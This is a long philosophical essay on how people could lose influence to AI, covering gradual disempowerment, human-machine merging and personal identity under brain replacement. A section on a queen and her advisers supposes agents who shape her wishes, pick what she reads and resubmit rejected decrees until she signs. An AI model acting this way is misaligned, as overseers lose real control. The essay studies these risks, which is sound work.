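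Selection among people is also slow. As Bostrom points out, a couple can have at most about one child a year, and the child takes about fifteen years to reach sexual maturity. Businesses open and close much faster, and they copy one another's methods. An office that pays Ruth to do what software does more cheaply may lose its donors within a year or two. So competition could remove human thought from most jobs, and perhaps leave the people who did them without an income, long before it affected what kinds of mind exist.

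Gradual replacement could change this. If Ruth's brain consisted of artificial parts, she could switch some off to save power or replace them with a shared service. She could also be copied. The premises of Bostrom's scenario would then apply to her much as they do to uploads.

### Whether minds would stay whole

Bostrom admits that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be roughly the size of a human mind. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the same executive module, so standard interfaces might hardly work at all. He refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms employ people instead of buying every service on the market because using the market has its own costs, such as finding suppliers and negotiating contracts. Similarly, a mind might do its own arithmetic because explaining each problem to a supplier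 would take longer than solving it.

But these costs depend on technology. Human abilities are bundled in one brain partly because brains have no fast connections to one another and nobody can copy their parts. Bostrom sees no good reason to be confident that the same bundle would be best without those limits. Even if the best bundle were as complex as a human mind, it might work entirely differently. A single language model can translate, write and plan, which is some evidence for bundling, but not evidence that the bundle has to be human.

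### Whether only a world authority could prevent it

If competition did favour the outsourcers, Bostrom thinks trying to stop them from ever arising would be hopeless, because some people alive today would happily outsource everything and make many copies of themselves, and others might become willing to as they learned or enhanced themselves. He would instead change what competition rewards by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their own functions. Individuals would not voluntarily pay enough for this, because everyone who wanted such minds to survive could leave the expense to others.

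He argues that a single country could not keep up this policy either, because it would become less productive and lose ground to countries without it. He concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution, meaning a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code that enforced itself.

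This conclusion seems too strong. If the subsidy reduced a country's annual growth from 3 per cent to 2.9 per cent, a rival that started at the same size would be only about 10 per cent larger after a century. The country might keep its independence for a very long time, especially if it had allies or if defence was cheaper than attack. Bostrom could answer that such small differences would soon add up in an economy of uploads that doubled within days.

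He acknowledges another difficulty, which is that uploads who kept their own functions might join the winning side in a war over resources, and would be safe after its victory if they could commit themselves permanently and verifiably to the alliance. He regards such an alliance as a singleton formed in a needlessly wasteful way. If so, his claim that only a singleton would work is nearly true by definition, since any arrangement stable enough to protect these minds everywhere would count as one. He also concedes that trying to create a singleton now could increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime.

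### Institutions that no longer need people

People might lose influence even if no faster-copying rivals appeared. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI could erode human control of the economy, culture and the state without any sudden leap in ability or any hostile AI system. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues presented a version of the argument, *Position* (2025), at a machine learning conference. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and reasonably content. It would lose that reason if nearly all its revenue came from data centres.

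Restrepo's figures show how much bargaining power people could lose. In the first row of the table, a strike by half the workforce could cut output by a quarter. In the last row, the same strike would cut output by 0.005 per cent, little enough for an employer or government to ignore. Losses in one area could also make losses in another more likely. People with less money have less influence over politicians, and politicians who need people less may do less to protect their incomes.

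However, institutions also look after people they don't need. Many countries pay for the care of people who will never work again. This suggests that institutions don't serve people only out of dependence, though many of the people receiving care have relatives whose work and votes do matter. Nobody has seen how a state treats its citizens when it needs hardly any of them.

Critics of the economic part of the argument say that people could still get income from property. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that people would stop earning wages, but expects a small fraction of them to keep owning capital that brings in a large income. Very capable AI could invest it for them. A commenter in the online discussion *gradual disempowerment* similarly expects companies run by AI to pass most of their profits to shareholders. Shareholders already understand little of what their companies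 do, and usually benefit anyway. On this view, power would become concentrated among some people, but humanity as a whole would not lose it.

That would leave most people with little power anyway, and even the owners would depend on a state to enforce their claims. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on investments can't if she loses them. Owners might also keep their rights on paper without being able to use them. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. But British monarchs lost their power partly by force. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed. If people had to be defeated in a similar way, their loss of influence would look less gradual and more like the sudden takeover it is supposed to contrast with.

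*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios also assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. But a gradual loss gives people time to react. Workers whose wages were falling could vote to restrict AI, but they would have to do so while politicians still needed their votes, and they might hesitate if they expected other countries to keep developing it.

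## Humans as the source of goals and authority

Arguments about speed and wages concern what people contribute to the work. Another view is that people matter because they decide what the work is for, even if they do little of the computing. A government that no longer needed anyone's labour could still take instructions from its voters. Ruth's letters exist because she wanted a law changed, and if the software writes better letters than she does, it still serves her aim.

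### Musk's three layers

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Fridman asks what use people would be to a superintelligent species, and Musk sees some argument for people as a "source of will". He divides a person's thinking into three layers. The limbic system supplies urges such as hunger and lust, the cortex thinks and plans, and phones, laptops and other computers form a digital layer on top. Musk considers the cortex much smarter than the limbic system, but he thinks it works largely to satisfy the limbic system's urges. His main example is that people put a great deal of planning into sex, mostly without wanting children, and dating apps now add gigawatts of computing to the same end. In a benign future, he suggests, AI might also simply work to satisfy the human limbic system.

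Inverse's *Elon Musk says Neuralink could bring A.I. superintelligence to the brain* had earlier reported Musk's hope that a digital superintelligence could sit above the cortex, be vastly more intelligent, and still coexist peacefully with both older layers.

If Musk is right about the brain, the more capable part of a system doesn't always take charge, but that doesn't show that a digital layer would serve the cortex and limbic system. Those two share a body, so a cortex that ignored hunger would starve too. A company's servers, though, keep running when a customer dies. A digital system can also have an owner whose aims differ from the user's, as when a dating app's user wants to meet someone and its owner wants her to keep paying.

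This picture also oversimplifies the brain. Neuroscientists have largely given up the idea that evolution placed a thinking cortex on top of a reptile's brain, and the cortex and the limbic system constantly influence each other. Fridman objected that people also want power and want to relieve suffering. Musk attributed the desire for power to the limbic system but acknowledged that some goals are "fairly cerebral", such as his own wish to understand the universe. That concession weakens his argument, because if the cortex can produce its own goals, a newer layer needn't take its goals from an older one, and a digital layer might produce some too.

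An online essay, *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, compares modern machine learning to an artificial cortex. Nobody has built an artificial version of the subcortex, the deeper part of the brain, but the essay argues that machines probably don't need one to make the economy independent of human thinking. If so, human thinking could become unnecessary while people were still the only part of the system that wanted anything.

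### Merging in order to stay in charge

Sam Altman (2017), who runs OpenAI, called a merger of people and machines "probably our best-case scenario" in *The Merge*. The merger could involve electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. Altman reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so they would do better as one team whose members care about each other. Otherwise, people might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's main software at startup and is not needed after that.

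This argument for avoiding a conflict leaves open who on the team would set the goals. Altman's evidence that the merger had already begun suggests that it might not be the humans. He wrote that phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines decide what they think, and he found the algorithms very hard to resist himself. In Musk's terms, the newest layer was already directing the older ones. Hudson (2017) added in *We're not in the merge* that Altman was assuming the machines would want to bring people along.

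Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more explicit about keeping people in charge. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that somebody will eventually build a superintelligent AI unless a world government can stop every small group from trying. People working with hand-held tools could not compete with a system that thinks a thousand times faster. Even if many such systems kept one another in check, people would, in his view, be like their pets. He therefore wants people and machines to work together more and more closely. The first step would be software in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture. Designers could also split an AI's planning, acting and interpreting into separate components and have people give feedback between them. Brain implants might then cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and eventually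 people might upload their minds. With human feedback at every step, he argues, people would be less tempted to leave high-level planning to the AI, which would then be less likely to act against human values.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours in 2024, called this a false hope. Someone who wanted to fly from New York to London as fast as possible would not build a machine around a bird, because the bird would only slow it down. Wiblin expected businesses and countries to drop the human part under the same pressure that makes them adopt AI. A merger would last only if governments banned AI without a human in it. He also thought that dangerous AI might arrive in five or ten years, before implants were good enough.

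Buterin answered that flight is easy to specify, whereas success in the world often depends on politics, and people evolved to handle alliances, deception and signalling. He added that engineers already build AI around humans, the bird in this analogy, by training it on text and video that people made. The use of this training data shows that people were needed to make the machine, but not that it needs them afterwards. The point about politics holds only while people are better at politics than machines are. Buterin conceded that competition might win in the end. Earlier in the interview, he had argued that in any competitive world, the side that hands all its decisions to the machines will win. That argument also counts against merged people if they keep any decisions for their biological brains.

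In "Humanity's Next Leap", an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball expects everyone to have something like a company of ten AI workers, then a hundred, then a thousand. Each person would be the chief executive of an organisation that runs around the clock. People would be limited by the number and quality of their goals, their charisma, their personal connections and their access to energy, rather than by technical skill. Ball thinks people will probably need to augment their brains to keep up, perhaps with earphones or headsets that read brain activity. These devices could also give AI access to tacit knowledge, which people use but can't write down. With enough brain data, he suggests, an AI might express a user's desires better than she could. For example, it could detect how the themes of an unwritten essay connect in her mind and produce the essay in seconds.

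Ball wants each person to be free to refuse to merge, but he doubts that this freedom will survive market competition, because people who merge would probably outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". He thinks governments may eventually have to protect those who opt out. His comparison with chief executives also gives a reason to doubt that merging is necessary, since they already direct thousands of people without any connection to those people's brains.

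### Being part of the system and being obeyed by it

A component does some of the processing that produces a system's results. A principal, in law and economics, is someone on whose behalf others act. The worker who solved a CAPTCHA for GPT-4 was a component but not a principal. A dead woman whose executors carry out her will is still their principal in a sense, although she does no processing. *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, another online essay, lists "helper AIs" and "supercharged biological human brains" as separate aims. People could be the principals of helper AIs without being components of them.

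Suppose a queen approves every decree that her advisers draft. They are much cleverer than she is, and she has never refused one.

The queen can set the kingdom's goals without helping with the drafting. She could tell her advisers to keep bread cheap and avoid wars, then go hunting, and she would still be directing them if they did as she asked. But if keeping bread cheap one year required a war over a grain port, the advisers couldn't work out from her instructions which aim she would rather give up. They would have to ask her or guess. Such gaps are a good reason for the regular feedback that Buterin wants, though the queen can give it by messenger, without an implant.

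After recording thousands of the queen's answers, the advisers might be able to predict the rest. They could then stop asking, as Ruth's office did, and even go on governing by the queen's preferences after her death. So a system can learn goals from a person and keep pursuing them without that person, but it loses a way to find out that it has got them wrong. The queen might change her mind about war after seeing one, and although the advisers might predict that too, only she could confirm it.

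She could check on them with little effort. Suppose the advisers issue 10,000 decrees a year, and she would object to 1 per cent of them. If she reads 100 chosen at random, the chance that she finds at least one she would object to is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If she reads 300, or 3 per cent of the total, the chance is about 95 per cent. She would then be a very small but useful component, provided that the advisers didn't pick the sample and that they acted on her objections.

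People often direct experts whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient who knows nothing about anaesthesia can still decide whether to have an operation, because she understands the likely results well enough to prefer one to another. Likewise, the queen directs her advisers if the decrees would have been different had she wanted something different. We can't tell whether this is so from the fact that she has approved every decree. The advisers may draft only what they expect her to want, in which case her wishes shape every decree. Or, if she refused a tariff, they might resubmit it every week under a new name until she signed it.

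Even if the queen's decrees match her wishes perfectly, her advisers may have shaped those wishes by choosing what she reads and whom she meets. Altman makes a similar complaint about his phone. The device that writes Ball's essay might express what its user thinks or decide it for her, and she might not be able to tell which.

A queen with an implant might understand more of the drafts, but she would still decide slowly, which would limit how many she could judge. The implant would also give the advisers, or whoever controlled it, a more direct way to influence her. Buterin accepts that devices that can read people's minds and write to them are dangerous. He wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead their development instead of companies with proprietary technology. Open development might make tampering harder, but the user would still have to decide how far to trust a part of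 herself that she couldn't follow.

### Roles that better performance cannot take over

A machine can do a person's job better than she can and still not replace her as the one the work is meant to benefit. A surgical patient contributes almost nothing to her operation, but a better surgeon can't take her place, because the operation is for her good. Clynes and Kline's sleeping astronaut had the same role for most of the voyage. Machines might turn out to have interests that deserve attention too, but people would then share the role with them, regardless of skill. People would lose it only if none were left to benefit. However, the role gives them no power to make anyone look after them, so a system could still neglect them.

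Legal and democratic authority depends on rules about who may decide. A parliament chosen by a program's forecast would have no mandate, even if the forecast were perfect, because the law requires people to vote. A judge's ruling binds the parties because she holds the office, even if a program would have ruled better. Legislators could change these rules, perhaps by letting programs settle small claims and later larger ones. American law already lets programs make contracts that nobody has reviewed, though these bind the people or firms using the programs. Human authority could also become a formality without any change in the law, as a queen's would if her refusals had no effect.

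In other cases, people want the maker or performer to be human. Motorcycles are faster than any sprinter, but the Olympic 100 metres is still a race between humans. Chess engines have been stronger than the world champion for about twenty years, and people still follow the championship. Humans keep this role as long as people want them to. Audiences could lose interest, or a generation that grew up with machine-made music might not care who wrote a song. Fraud could also weaken the role, because a buyer who can't tell a handmade bowl from a machine-made one has to trust the label.

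People could lose even this last role if they merge with machines. Cycling officials check bicycles for hidden motors because spectators want to know what the rider can do. An athlete or chess player who merged with a machine to stay competitive might become too much like a machine for anyone to want to watch.

### Danaher on the cyborg utopia

The legal scholar John Danaher takes an unusually favourable view of human obsolescence. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, so societies should hasten its automation. He worries much more about automating the rest of life. Machines could block human achievement, make the world harder to understand, monopolise people's attention and manipulate them. They could also turn people into "moral patients", who passively receive benefits, instead of agents who bring about change.

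Wiblin, in his interview with Buterin, doubted that this would be so terrible. He had enjoyed his childhood, when his parents gave him a safe place to play and he didn't understand what they were doing. Buterin replied that many people would rather live harshly as a lion than peacefully as a sheep, citing people with more than ten million dollars who keep working. Wiblin suspected that such people are overrepresented in the news, and that many others are happy with a quiet family life. Both may be right about different people. But unlike children, the people in the future they were discussing could not expect to grow up and take charge of their own lives.

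One of Danaher's remedies is a "cyborg utopia", in which people integrate themselves with technology. He defends the idea at length but finds it less attractive than it first appears. It might reverse people's growing irrelevance outside work. According to Michael Pitts's review of *Automation and Utopia*, cyborgs could also keep humanity's "cognitive niche", the reliance on thinking that gave the species its original advantage. Pitts reports Danaher's objections that a cyborg society would probably preserve the harms of employment, make people more dependent on machines and disrupt humanist values. The technology is also too far off to improve anyone's life much in the near future.

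The objection about employment isn't decisive, because a country could give its cyborgs a basic income and let them stop working. But Ball's prediction about competition supports Danaher. If merged people outcompete everyone else, workers may need expensive implants just to keep their jobs. As for humanist values, the essay *Cyborgs r us* dismisses the fear that becoming a cyborg threatens human dignity, and traces that fear to a mistaken division between mind and matter. However, it concludes that if cyborgs differ less from other people than critics fear, they also have less to gain. Worries about privacy, surveillance and unequal access remain either way.

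Danaher prefers a "virtual utopia", though he admits that it looks like giving up. In it, people pursue games and other projects in worlds that machines sustain. These worlds need not be computer simulations, and what happens in them can matter emotionally and morally, but the stakes are lower than survival or power. Different people could choose different worlds, so nobody would have to impose a single ideal on everyone.

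Pitts objects that Danaher doesn't explain how the virtual utopia would avoid the ethical problems he finds in the cyborg one, or what would stop the owners of the virtual worlds from exploiting the people in them. Dependence on machines seems at least as great a problem there, since the machines would maintain the players' surroundings as well as their bodies. Players could still achieve things, because a game tests a person's skill, which still has worth when a machine plays better. But winning would give them no say over who ran the servers. For that they would need legal authority outside the game, and enough understanding of the machines to use that authority.

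## Personal identity when the brain is gradually replaced

Merging with machines would not help people stay in control of them if those people did not survive the merger. Schneider writes in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019) that she doesn't know whether Musk and others who promote the idea have considered what philosophers say about survival. She warns that people who enhance themselves might end their own lives without realising it. Ruth's husband had the same worry about her final operation, and whether she survives may depend on how she loses her brain.

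### Three ways to lose a brain

In the original story, surgeons replace Ruth's brain in place, piece by piece, with functional duplicates. Healthy people might also want this, to live longer. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* cites Bostrom's observation that brains start to decay permanently after a few decades, while microprocessors don't have this limit.

She could also lose it if somebody makes an upload of her brain and destroys the original. If the scan is harmless, the upload and the original brain may both exist for a while.

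Augmentation follows a different route, in which the machine grows alongside the brain. In a variant of Ruth's case, her illness spares her brain, and at forty she gets an add-on that doubles in capacity every year. When she is seventy, it has about a million times the capacity of her brain, and then a stroke kills the brain. Nobody has replaced or copied any part of it. The machine keeps running, and the next morning it finishes a letter she began the day before.

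The stroke destroys a trivial share of the processing. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, and a millionth of that is 86,000, about as many as a major stroke destroys in three seconds. But the brain's share of the processing doesn't show what the brain was still doing, so it is as poor a guide to whether Ruth survives as it was to the brain's usefulness. Her memories, habits and wishes may have spread into the machine over thirty years, because it took part whenever she remembered or decided something. Or a machine with the same capacity may only have translated, calculated and looked up statutes, while everything she remembered and wanted stayed in her brain.

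In an interview with Horgan for *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Schneider describes an imaginary product that comes close to gradual replacement of the brain. A shop in 2040 might sell a package called "Merge", which gradually augments a customer's mental functions and moves them to the cloud over five years. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil asks how a brain enhanced a millionfold by implants would differ from a machine intelligence modelled on the brain and then enhanced. The two might have exactly the same abilities, but one began as a living person and the other as a design, and philosophers disagree about whether such a history matters.

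### Death or a small stroke

Ruth survives the stroke on some theories of personal identity and not on others. The answers in the table assume that artificial parts can be conscious, which is a separate dispute.

| Theory | Replacement in place | Growth, then the brain dies | Copying, then deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Ruth survives | She survives if enough of her psychology is in the machine | She survives, on most versions |
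| Pattern view | She survives | She survives if the machine carries her pattern | She survives |
| Closest continuer | She survives | She survives if the machine is close enough to her | She survives if no closer rival exists |
| Embodied mind | Disputed | She dies, unless the machine already helped to sustain her consciousness | She dies |
| Animalism | She may survive while her body lives | She dies when her body dies | She dies |

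On the psychological continuity theory, a person survives if overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character link her to someone later. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this more exact in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by counting a person on one day as strongly connected to a person on another if they have at least half as many direct links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Direct links include remembering an experience and carrying out an earlier intention. A seventy-year-old may remember nothing of being five, but a chain of strongly connected days still links her to that child.

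If Ruth's memories and wishes have spread into the machine, the chain continues after the stroke. The system still has her plans from yesterday, and losing the brain affects her as a small stroke would, removing a few memories. If her memories and wishes stayed in the brain, the chain ends with it. The machine can still look up statutes, but it has no memories of a childhood and no wish of its own to see a law changed, so Ruth is dead even though 99.9999 per cent of the system is still running.

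Kurzweil holds a version of this theory on which a person is a pattern. He compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years while the water keeps changing. Schneider calls this view patternism. On this view, a person is rather like a program, which can move from a brain to a computer. But by the age of seventy, Ruth's whole system computes very differently from her brain at forty. If she needs exactly the same pattern to survive, she stopped existing long before the stroke. If the pattern may change gradually, patternism implies the same thing about her survival as psychological continuity does.

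The philosopher Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, objects that a person can't be a pattern, because many objects can share a pattern, as all copies of *Moby-Dick* share an arrangement of words. A pattern of this kind can't change, any more than the number seventeen can, whereas a person falls asleep and wakes up. Kurzweil could answer that he is one particular instance of his pattern. Olson considers that claim harmless but points out that it doesn't explain how anyone could move to a computer. A book is also an instance of a pattern, and it stays where it is when someone reads it aloud over the telephone.

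Robert Nozick's closest continuer theory, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), holds that a later being is Ruth if it grew out of her, resembles her closely enough, and resembles her more closely than anything else does. Nozick's example was the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. Three members who kept meeting in Istanbul would be the Circle if all the others had died, but if a larger group had kept meeting in America, that group would be the Circle instead.

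After the stroke, the machine is the only candidate for being Ruth, so she survives if it is close enough to her. But suppose a surgeon rescues the brain and keeps it alive separately. The brain might then be closer to Ruth than the machine is, in which case the machine would not be Ruth, even though it had not changed. Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside facts like this.

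The embodied mind view is much less favourable to growth. Jeff McMahan defends it in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), and Peter Unger defends a similar view in *Identity, Consciousness and Value* (1990). On McMahan's account, a person survives as long as enough of her brain survives and can still produce consciousness. One reason to accept this is that someone who expects severe dementia can reasonably fear the pain she may feel then, even if she won't remember her present life. Her ability to feel the pain seems to matter more than her memories. On this view, Ruth's stroke kills her even if the machine has all her memories.

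Ruth might still survive on the add-on alone if it had become something like a third hemisphere, already helping to produce her consciousness. Surgeons have removed half of a child's brain to treat epilepsy, and the child survived because the other half could sustain a mind. A defender of the view would have to decide whether an artificial part could ever belong to the same brain. The answer would also determine whether Ruth survives replacement in place.

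Olson thinks people are probably animals, a view known as animalism. Ruth sees an organism in the mirror, and she seems to be exactly where it is. No organism could become a computer program, so the machine that finishes her letter isn't Ruth, even if it has her memories. When her brain dies, her breathing stops, and she dies with her body. If the machine kept her heart and lungs going, animalists might disagree about whether the organism was still alive, as people disagree about bodies on ventilators. But if surgeons replaced, in place, only the parts of her brain that do the thinking, the animal might live on, as it can with an artificial heart. Ruth would then survive even if the new parts felt nothing.

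### The argument from small steps

Replacement in place seems safer than copying because each operation changes so little. Chalmers turns this into an argument about a man who has 1 per cent of his brain replaced every month for 100 months. Applied to Ruth, it goes as follows:

1. After each operation, the patient is the same person as before it.
2. If this is true of all 100 operations, the patient at the end is the same person as the patient at the start.
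3. So the patient at the end is Ruth.

Premise 2 follows from the logic of identity, because if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Denying premise 1 means claiming that replacing some particular 1 per cent of Ruth's brain kills her. Surgeons could then divide that operation into smaller ones, until her death depended on a single neuron. Chalmers thinks this is hard to accept, since neurons die in everyone and people might then be dying without noticing. He also argues that if Ruth stayed conscious throughout, no single replacement would interrupt her stream of consciousness, so one stream would run through the whole process. He considers this extremely strong grounds for thinking that she would remain the same person throughout.

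But small steps can lead to a different person. Parfit imagined a range of operations that he called the combined spectrum. In the mildest, surgeons replace a few of the patient's cells and alter a few memories. In each operation further along, they replace slightly more, and the new cells and memories resemble those of the film star Greta Garbo. At the far end, nothing of the patient's body or mind remains, and the woman who wakes up is just like Garbo.

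Each operation differs little from the next, so it seems that if the patient would survive one, she would survive the next. Yet she clearly doesn't survive the last. Either there is a sharp line where a few more cells would make the difference between life and death, or there are operations after which it is neither true nor false that she has survived. Parfit preferred the second answer. Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023), a set of course notes, agrees with him that the result casts doubt on this whole style of argument. The notes compare the middle cases to an altered table. One can say how many of its original parts the table has, but whether it is "really" the original table is what Parfit called an empty question.

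The spectrum shows that we can't conclude that Ruth survives just because each step is small. It doesn't show that she dies in replacement in place, because functional duplicates preserve her psychology, while the Garbo operations destroy it too. For a psychological theorist, none of the 100 operations in replacement in place removes anything that matters. Someone who thinks survival depends on the biological brain can say that each removes a hundredth of what matters, so she survives to a smaller and smaller degree.

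Chalmers replies that, if so, the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain would be gradually killing everyone. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a living brain replaces its molecules with others of the same kind, whereas surgeons would install something different from outside. A defender of the biological view could therefore hold that people survive natural turnover but would not survive replacement with silicon.

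Small steps give even less reason to think a person survives when a machine is added to the brain than when it gradually replaces the brain. Each year's addition to Ruth's machine is easy to accept because it takes nothing away from her brain, but the stroke destroys the whole brain at once. There would be a stronger case that she survives if her brain failed over ten years while the machine took over its remaining functions one by one. That would be a slow replacement, though with parts that nobody had designed as duplicates.

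### Whether identity is what matters

Parfit also doubted that people should care so much about the yes-or-no question. In an interview, Parfit (1995) recalled that a case imagined by David Wiggins had drawn him into philosophy. Surgeons divide a person's brain and transplant the halves into two empty skulls, and two people wake up, each fully psychologically continuous with the original. They can't both be the original person, because they are two different people, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. So the original person seems to be neither.

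However, if only one transplant had worked, most people would say that the patient had survived. It would be strange if the other transplant's success made the outcome as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what people have reason to want is psychological connection and continuity with someone in the future, which usually come with identity but don't require it.

Parfit's view could change how Ruth thinks about the stroke. Suppose 60 per cent of her memories and wishes have spread into the machine. Once she knows this, what the machine can feel, and how it came to have those memories, Parfit would say she knows everything that matters. Whether the system would "really" be her may be an empty question. The stroke would be a great loss, but not as bad as ordinary death.

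This is hard to believe about one's own future. If a doctor told Ruth that the system would be in pain next week, she would want to know whether she would feel the pain, and "60 per cent" doesn't sound like an answer. Courts would also have to decide whether her husband was a widower, but he could decide whether to care for the system without waiting for their ruling. Even Olson (2022), who thinks that nobody could move to a computer by a transfer of information, asks in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* whether uploading might serve people's interests just as well as survival would.

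### A brain and a computer that drift apart

The machine's own account would probably be poor evidence of whether Ruth had survived. *Where Am I?*, a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978), shows why. The narrator, also called Dennett, has to recover a warhead that gives off radiation harmful only to brains, so surgeons in Houston put his brain in a vat and connect it to his body by radio. He names the brain Yorick. His body is lost underground, and he later wakes up in a new one.

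He then learns that technicians have built a computer duplicate of his brain, called Hubert. It has been receiving the same input as Yorick, and its output has been identical for weeks. A switch sets which of them controls the body. He notices no difference when he flips it, and he can begin a sentence with one in control and finish it with the other. He comes to think of Hubert as a spare brain and believes he would survive as long as either kept working with a body.

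At the end of "Where Am I?", the narrator is giving a lecture when he flips the switch that transfers control of his body between his brain and its computer copy. The other mind takes over and thanks God that he has finally done it. The two had drifted slightly out of step two weeks earlier, and the difference grew rapidly because each was in a slightly different state when it received the same input. The mind without control had heard its voice say things it didn't mean, and it says the experience was "like being carried around in a cage". The narrator hadn't known it was there.

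If the vat had failed while Yorick and Hubert matched, no one could have noticed, including the narrator if Hubert was in control. A psychological theorist would hardly call the failure a small stroke, but McMahan could still call it the death of the original person. Once the two had diverged, shutting down either would have ended a separate train of thought and feeling, so it would have killed someone on a psychological view too.

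If Ruth's machine says after the stroke that it feels fine, this shows only that the part controlling its speech reports feeling fine. Worse, the machine might have taken over her speech and movement before the stroke, while her brain's thinking diverged from its own. Her colleagues could then have talked to the machine for years without knowing that Ruth disagreed with what it was saying. Ruth would have died when her brain did, while her colleagues thought they were still talking to her.

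Drift is less likely if the two parts are closely connected. Yorick and Hubert received the same input but couldn't communicate with each other, so nothing corrected small differences between them. The halves of a healthy brain exchange signals constantly. An add-on would need a similarly rich connection to Ruth's brain, and a slow implant might not provide it.

### Schneider's case against merging

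Schneider argues that a merger would be fatal on several plausible theories of the person, though she doesn't claim to know which theory is right. If a person's survival depends on a working brain, replacing too much of it with chips will kill her, a danger Schneider calls "brain drain". If chips can't be conscious, replacing the wrong part would end her life as a conscious being even sooner. On the view that there are no selves, nobody's survival is at stake, though someone who holds this view might still want to add more intelligent beings to the universe.

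Schneider's main argument against patternism comes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but after the scan he is still lying in the scanner. He and the android both have his pattern, but only one of them can be Jake, so having the pattern can't be enough to be Jake. Schneider suggests also requiring that a person follow a continuous path through space and time, which the man in the scanner does and the android doesn't.

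Olson has a similar objection to copying. He imagines that two philosophical societies, one British and one Austrian, have scans of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants to question a replica, to spare Wittgenstein the ordeal, while the Austrian society wants to bring him back to life to attract tourists. Both would have to do the same thing with the scan. If copying were enough for survival, there would be no difference between reviving Wittgenstein and making a replica of him.

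An optimist can answer that copying resembles the divided-brain case, so Jake survives as both men in the sense that matters, even if he isn't identical to either. Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply, though he says it raises awkward questions about who would own Jake's possessions.

Neither objection applies so easily to growth. Ruth's system has a continuous history, and there is never a second Ruth alongside the first. Olson himself says that such duplication cases are hard to construct for gradual uploading, though he thinks the deeper problem is that people are material things. So Schneider's argument from *Mindscan* is strong against copying, but her case against gradual merging depends on "brain drain", which assumes that a person needs her biological brain.

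Kurzweil seems to have moved towards a similar distinction. According to Mind Matters (2025), which argues for the existence of the soul, his 2024 book accepts that a copy probably isn't the original person but holds that gradual replacement preserves identity. Mind Matters objects that both methods preserve the pattern, so if only one preserves the person, something besides the pattern must matter. That seems right, but the other factor needn't be a soul. In gradual replacement, each stage of the working brain helps to produce the next, whereas in copying, a scanner produces the copy. Olson suspects that material things can persist only by causing their own continued existence, and someone could use this requirement to argue that gradual replacement preserves the person but copying doesn't.

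Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy are equivalent with respect to personal identity. Chalmers approaches the same conclusion by speeding up the replacement. If a person could survive it over years, it is hard to see why they couldn't survive it over hours, then minutes, then seconds, and finally all at once. He finds this suggestive but not conclusive. A person can survive drinking a bottle of whisky over a month but perhaps not over a minute, even though there is no exact speed at which it becomes deadly.

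Disagreement among philosophers strengthens Schneider's warning. In *The unimportance of identity*, Parfit describes a similar split over teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a traveller and builds an exact duplicate on Mars. Some people regard this as the fastest way to travel, and others as a way to die and leave a replica. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death. Survival was chosen by 67 per cent of those who favoured a psychological theory of personal identity, compared with 12 per cent of those who favoured a biological theory.

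How much this uncertainty should count depends on what someone has to lose. Schneider would prefer slow biological enhancements to chips, but says that if she had a month to live she might try some chips and hope for the best. In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar makes a related argument modelled on Pascal's wager. If machines can't think, a person who uploads herself dies, and if they can, she gains only what life as an upload offers beyond a biological life that medicine may already have made longer and healthier. Agar therefore considers uploading a bad bet for anyone with good biological prospects. The argument has much less force for Ruth when her brain is failing.

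### Growing out of oneself

Even if she never had a stroke, a woman whose mind grew for thirty years might keep little of who she was at the start. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge raised this worry in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), while discussing immortality. He thought a mind that stayed the same size would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, so it would have to grow to live indefinitely. But he asked what fellow feeling a mind that grew great enough could have for the soul it once was. He thought it would still be everything the original was, but also vastly more.

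Gradual replacement can remove a person's original memories and traits, or keep them and add others. Suppose that Ruth's system loses 5 per cent of its remaining original memories and traits every year. It changes very little from day to day, so psychological continuity is never broken. But after *t* years only 0.95^*t* of the original is left, which is less than half after fourteen years and less than 1 per cent after ninety. On a theory of identity that requires only overlapping chains of psychological connections, the final system is still Ruth. On the same theory, someone who very gradually acquired Greta Garbo's character would remain the same person, provided that each change had the right kind of cause. Parfit thought that direct connections also mattered, so on his view Ruth has less reason to care about the system as the years pass.

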